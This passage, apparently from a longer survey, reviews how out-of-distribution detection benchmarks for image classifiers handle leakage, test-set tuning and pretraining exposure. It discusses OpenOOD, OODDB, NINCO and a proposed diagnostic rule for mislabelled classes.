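Removing ID objects from a test set does not address OOD exposure during pretraining. A picture of a fur seal with no ID object in it is a valid outlier for ImageNet-1K, but a backbone may have trained on thousands of other pictures of fur seals.

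### Tuning on the test outliers

Many detectors have settings that a researcher must choose, such as the number of neighbours k. If the researcher tries several values and keeps the one that works best on the test outliers, the published score is too high, because a developer would not have those outliers in advance.

*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measures this effect in a neighbouring field, the detection of anomalous graphs. Across three datasets and 12 detectors, selecting models with the test labels scored 4.83 points higher on average than selecting them with normal validation data. With the normal and anomalous classes swapped, the difference was 5.00 points. An improvement of a few points over earlier detectors could therefore come entirely from the selection procedure.

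OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues described at the start, guards against this with separate outliers for three purposes:

- **Validation outliers**, for choosing settings. With CIFAR-10 as the task, these are 1,000 pictures from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet.
- **Training outliers**, for methods such as outlier exposure. For the CIFAR tasks, the benchmark provides TIN-597, which has 597 ImageNet classes.
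- **Test outliers**, for the final score only.

No class may appear in more than one group. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, because some of its training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

Removing shared classes does not remove every similarity between training and test outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with TIN-597 reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 80.27% for maximum softmax probability. On far-OOD data it reached only 81.41%, slightly less than nearest-neighbour distance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. The two datasets share a style, although they have no classes in common.

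The benchmark also leaves out LSUN-R and a similar set because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. LSUN-R was one of the unexposed sets in Miyai and colleagues' 2023 experiments. If the artefacts made its images easier to flag, the comparison exaggerated how much harder the exposed ImageNet photographs were to detect.

These rules cover outliers that a researcher deliberately gives to a detector, but not those in a backbone's pretraining data. OpenOOD v1.5 makes an explicit exception for CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on far more than the ID images. SSB-hard, one of the benchmark's near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, contains 980 classes from ImageNet-21K. The benchmark would not allow a method to train on those classes as outliers, but a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already been trained on them with labels.

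Zhang and colleagues found that a linear probe on DINOv2 beat a supervised network of the same size in every detection test. Zero-shot CLIP was much better than the supervised network on far-OOD data but not clearly different on near-OOD data. The benchmark does not record what DINOv2 and CLIP were pretrained on, so exposure to OOD data or better general features could explain these results.

### A trained class labelled as OOD

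*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, traces a very low score to a different mistake. The task was to classify scanned documents from the Tobacco collection, with memos as near-OOD data. The detector switched off random groups of the network's attention heads, recorded how the features changed, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of those changes. Its AUROC was 32.6%, so it usually rated a memo as more typical of the ID data than an ID document.

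The network had trained on memos as one of its classes, and memos were still in the fit set. The test therefore counted memos as out-of-distribution even though the detector had been fitted on them as normal data.

Balachandran deleted the memos and trained the network again. The table gives the AUROC before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Memos in the fit set | Memos removed, network retrained |
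|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier given OOD labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The full study retrained 35 models, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup posts. The last row of the table shows a diagnostic like Li and colleagues' oracle. It perfectly separated memos from the other documents even when every real detector failed.

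The detectors failed because the fit set contained all the classes. If a researcher labels each class OOD in turn without changing such a detector, the AUROCs must average 50%, provided the classes have equal numbers of test documents. This is because the AUROC for separating memos from letters when memos are OOD and the AUROC when letters are OOD add up to 100%, as they do for every other pair of classes. Classes near the centre of the fit set score below 50%, as memos did, and unusual classes score above it.

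### A test for the mistake

Balachandran turned the contradiction in the table into a diagnostic rule. It flags a benchmark if a linear classifier trained with OOD labels has an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance stays below 65%. A new class that is merely difficult should usually fail the first condition. For example, posts about Mac hardware were hard for every detector (51% to 60%), but the linear classifier also reached only 88.2%.

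Balachandran tested the rule in 52 settings using four networks: a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each fine-tuned separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Setting | Best unsupervised AUROC | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained class labelled OOD, still in the fit set | 25–78% | 18 of 20 |
| Same class and network, but removed from the fit set | 81–100% | 0 of 20 |
| Outliers from another dataset | 64–100% | 1 of 12 |

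The second row is the most informative. The first experiment retrained the document network without memos and also removed them from the fit set, so it could not show which change mattered. In the second row, the network stayed the same, and removing the class from the fit set was enough to restore detection.

Both missed cases involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", which the detectors scored as unusual even when the fit set included cats. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, a difficult pair whose classes overlap in meaning.

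Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The rule flagged one, the same CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair, and none of the 18 far-OOD pairs. This mistake apparently does not occur in benchmarks that take their outliers from a separate dataset. The audit did not cover ImageNet-scale near-OOD sets, where class splits are more common.

The 52 settings are not independent because they share four networks, and Balachandran chose the thresholds from the single memo case. With ordinary network features, the rule flagged that case in only two of five runs. Removing the suspect class from the fit set and measuring again is more reliable than using the fixed thresholds, and neither method requires retraining the backbone.

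### Why this test does not reveal pretraining exposure

The 20 settings in the second row also show that the rule does not detect exposure during training. Each network had trained on the supposed outliers with labels, which is closer exposure than web pretraining would normally provide. But the outliers were not in the fit set, the distance detectors caught them, and the rule flagged none of the settings. That is the correct result for a test of fit-set leaks, but it means a benchmark can pass even when the network has seen every outlier.

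In Miyai and colleagues' MoCo v2 results, maximum softmax probability failed on exposed photographs but nearest-neighbour distance did not. The rule would also miss this harm, because it uses the better of two distance detectors.

A positive result would not indicate exposure either. It would mean that labels can separate two groups whose features lie close together, and the CIFAR-100 false alarm shows that this can happen without any leak. To identify exposure, a researcher needs information about the pretraining data or a second backbone with different pretraining.

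A related diagnostic measures how far classes mix in feature space. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, study benchmarks that treat one class of a dataset as anomalous and the rest as normal. For each image i, they find the k nearest images and count how many belong to another class:

$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours and y is an image's class. If eight of an image's ten neighbours belong to other classes, that image's value is 0.8. The class-leakage index is the average of these values over all images. With ten equally common classes, features that carried no information about class would give an index of about 0.9.

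The table compares this index with the share of tests in which the AUROC fell below 50%, averaged over three detectors. The comparison uses either raw pixels or compressed codes from a network trained only on the normal images.

| Dataset | Pixels: index / below chance | Codes: index / below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 / 3% | 0.23 / 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 / 43% | 0.79 / 50% |
| Imagenette | 0.78 / 43% | 0.84 / 50% |

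When classes overlap this much, a detector scores some held-out classes as more normal than the normal data and others as less normal. Reversing the score would improve detection of the first group but worsen detection of the second, and a developer does not know in advance which kind of anomaly the detector will encounter. Ascárate and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the index beside the AUROC. The index is an imperfect guide, since the compressed codes for Fashion-MNIST had a slightly lower index than the pixels but far more results below chance.

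Balachandran applied a version of this index to the 52 settings, and it found the leaked ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 52%). Fine-tuning had made each class a tight, separate cluster, so an image's neighbours nearly always shared its class, whether or not that class was in the fit set. The index detects overlapping classes but misses a separate class that is in the wrong list, which Balachandran's rule does detect.

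The index does not detect exposure either, but it could help explain the effects of exposure. Researchers could pretrain two backbones, one with the outlier classes and one without. A lower index for the exposed backbone would show that exposure had moved the outliers away from the ID images.

### Harder class splits

Pretrained models do too well on older benchmarks, a separate problem that several recent benchmarks address. In their 2024 survey, Miyai and colleagues note that the usual outlier sets for ImageNet-1K differ greatly in meaning from its classes. Researchers who use CLIP have therefore begun to split ImageNet's own classes into an ID group and an OOD group.

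*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces three harder tests. ImageNet-X has difficult semantic shifts, ImageNet-FS-X adds covariate shift, and Wilds-FS-X applies the same idea to real-world datasets. Recent CLIP-based detectors struggled on all three to varying degrees, and none was consistently the best.

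Two other benchmarks change how researchers choose the classes. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) label classes from ImageNet and Places365 as ID or OOD by how similar they are in meaning to the training classes. They found that a detector's measured quality depends on the similarity rule. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses manually selected classes from ImageNet-21K to limit differences in appearance, and many newer detectors lose their advantage on it.

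All of these designs raise the difficulty without removing exposure. CLIP has probably seen most ImageNet classes, on both sides of any split, and a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has trained on labeled images of the classes in ImageNet-OOD. But if a benchmark splits a single dataset and the pretraining data covered all of it, the ID and OOD images are about equally exposed, so a detector cannot succeed merely by telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score then measures detection among familiar things, but not how the detector would handle an unfamiliar outlier.

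### A benchmark for large pretrained models

OODDB, from the Politecnico di Torino, applies class splits to a wider range of data. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, chose five datasets: textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects in six visual styles. They randomly assigned about half the classes in each dataset to ID and the rest to OOD, and repeated this three times. In a second track, the fit set and the test images come from different styles, such as photographs and clip art.

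The table gives average AUROC on the first track for backbones without fine-tuning, using nearest-neighbour distance.

| Backbone | Pretraining data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, supervised | ImageNet-1K | 72.0% |
| ViT-B, DINO | ImageNet-1K | 73.0% |
| ViT-L, supervised | ImageNet-21K | 70.7% |
| BiT, supervised | ImageNet-21K | 76.7% |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | LVD-142M (142 million images) | 79.8% |

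The benchmark is far from saturated, since even DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 66.7%. More pretraining data did not always help, as the large supervised transformer did worse than the smaller DINO model despite pretraining on many more images and classes. These backbones also differ in size and training method, so the table does not isolate the effect of exposure.

Fine-tuning reduced the influence of the pretraining data. The best models with larger pretraining sets led the best ImageNet-1K models by up to 10 points without fine-tuning, but by less than six with it. Fine-tuned DINOv2 reached 88.6% on the first track.

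CLIP scored highest on the second track (81.7%), where a change of style misled the other detectors. It compared the test images only with class names, so it never used fit-set images in the wrong style. Class names worked less well for textures, aerial scenes and car models. On the first track, CLIP did much better with nearest-neighbour distance to real ID images than with class names.

OODDB controls exposure only through its choice of everyday objects, for which Cappio Borlino and colleagues chose the 100 classes that overlap least in meaning with ImageNet-1K's labels. This reduces class-level exposure for backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, on both the ID and the OOD side. It does not do so for CLIP or DINOv2, whose much larger pretraining sets probably include most of these objects. For those models, the benchmark mainly makes the task harder and more varied.

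### Outliers chosen for each model

A test set can be unfair if its designers used one model to select difficult examples. ImageNet-O, for example, contains images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ID class. When Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, ResNet-50 came last.

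Their alternative chooses a separate set of outliers for each model:

1. **Filter.** Remove ImageNet-21K classes that match, include or belong to an ImageNet-1K class. Also remove classes that usually appear with an ID object, such as "pool table" with "pool ball".
2. **Score.** For each remaining class, average the model's confidence over 150 images. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
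3. **Sort and group.** Order the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. **Test.** Pick 11 groups, from the easiest to the hardest, and test the model on 50 other images of each class.

Performance fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, where every model was close to chance. Some of the hardest outliers are difficult for people too. All 525 models labelled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a very similar-looking ID class. CLIP did well without training on the ID images, and its best version beat 96% of the other models.

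The filter works on class names, so it has the weakness described earlier. *In or Out?* found ID objects in 38.2% of the images it sampled from this benchmark.

The design also does not control exposure, and it can make the effects of exposure harder to see. Suppose one backbone trained on apples and gives them low confidence, while another did not and gives them high confidence. Apples fall in an easy group for the first model and a hard group for the second, so comparing the two models on their middle groups leaves apples out. The class averages from step 2 would be more useful, because researchers could use them to compare the same class across backbones that did and did not train on it.

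Using detection scores to define difficulty can also lead to circular findings. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap between labelled and unlabelled detectors grows as outliers get closer to the ID data. The measure of closeness was itself a detection score, and with an independent measure the correlation went from −0.79 to −0.035. The model-selected questions in OODBench, by Lin and colleagues, carry a similar risk.

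### New, specialised and synthetic images

A benchmark of photographs taken after a model's training cutoff would contain no exact copies of the model's training images, but the training data could still include other images of the same classes. Controlling exposure at the class level requires new kinds of objects, such as products launched after the cutoff. A newly named species may not qualify, because people may have photographed it for years under another name.

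New images can also differ from old ones in other ways, such as camera quality. A fair test would therefore use new photographs of both old and new objects, taken with the same equipment, and compare detection between the two. The test would also need to be replaced regularly, since later models may train on it.

Specialised images are less likely to appear in a web scrape. The industrial dataset *ICONIC-444* is a recent example. On one of its simplest tasks, which involves almonds, CLIP did poorly at both classifying the ID images and detecting outliers. *ICONIC-444* attributes this to too little coverage of such images in pretraining.

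That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark does not isolate it. Both the ID images and the outliers are unfamiliar to CLIP, so the zero-shot shift described earlier could produce the same result. The fine detail in the images also makes the task harder. Specialised data probably reduces exposure, but only a search of the pretraining data could show by how much. Publishing the images may end their advantage, because later scrapes can include them.

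Synthetic images can give researchers more control over content, depending on how they are made. Plain black images like those in NINCO's unit tests are easy to generate, but similar images may already be in the pretraining data, since black video frames turned up in CLIP's overlap audit. Realistic pictures from an image generator are new files, but the generator learned its objects and styles from existing pictures, so the pretraining data usually includes the same classes and styles.

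A better option is to invent an object and render it from a three-dimensional model. Researchers could place it in the same scenes and lighting as a familiar object, which would keep the appearance constant while varying pretraining exposure. They would have to render the ID objects too, or a detector could succeed by recognising computer graphics. An invented object still has familiar parts, such as wheels and handles, so this design controls exposure to the class but not to every feature.

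### Separate scores for exposed and unexposed outliers

A benchmark can report results on exposed outliers separately instead of trying to exclude them. The clearest existing example is NINCO, which gives separate results for the 55 classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and the nine that do not.

NINCO's history shows why researchers should check exposure for each class. Of its 64 classes, 35 came from Species, whose developers selected species that are not in ImageNet-21K. Yet *In or Out?* counts only nine NINCO classes as non-overlapping, so at least 26 of the 35 must overlap by its count. One likely reason is that a missing species can still belong to a broader class that is present, as the Galápagos fur seal belongs to "fur seal". A search for the exact name would wrongly mark such a class as unexposed.

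Two separate scores are not enough by themselves, because one group of classes may simply be harder. A reference backbone that trained on neither group can help correct for this. Let $G_{\text{exp}}$ be the improvement of the exposed backbone over the reference on exposed classes, and $G_{\text{un}}$ its improvement on unexposed classes. The quantity of interest is then

$$D = G_{\text{exp}} - G_{\text{un}}$$

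A group's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both backbones. In the six NINCO comparisons described earlier, the average D for FPR95 was 6.7 points with maximum softmax probability and −7.3 points with Mahalanobis distance. Both figures are uncertain because the unexposed group is small, and a class with a high initial error rate also has more room to improve.

This design measures exposure more directly than any of the harder benchmarks, but it depends on knowing what was in the backbone's pretraining data. Researchers can search an open corpus for each class and report how much exposure they find. If the corpus is closed, they may have to put many outliers in a third group, "unknown", rather than assume the backbone was never exposed to them.

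*In or Out?* also recommends publishing the result for every OOD class along with the average. For pretrained models, this also lets other researchers regroup the classes and recalculate the scores if a developer later reveals more about the training data.
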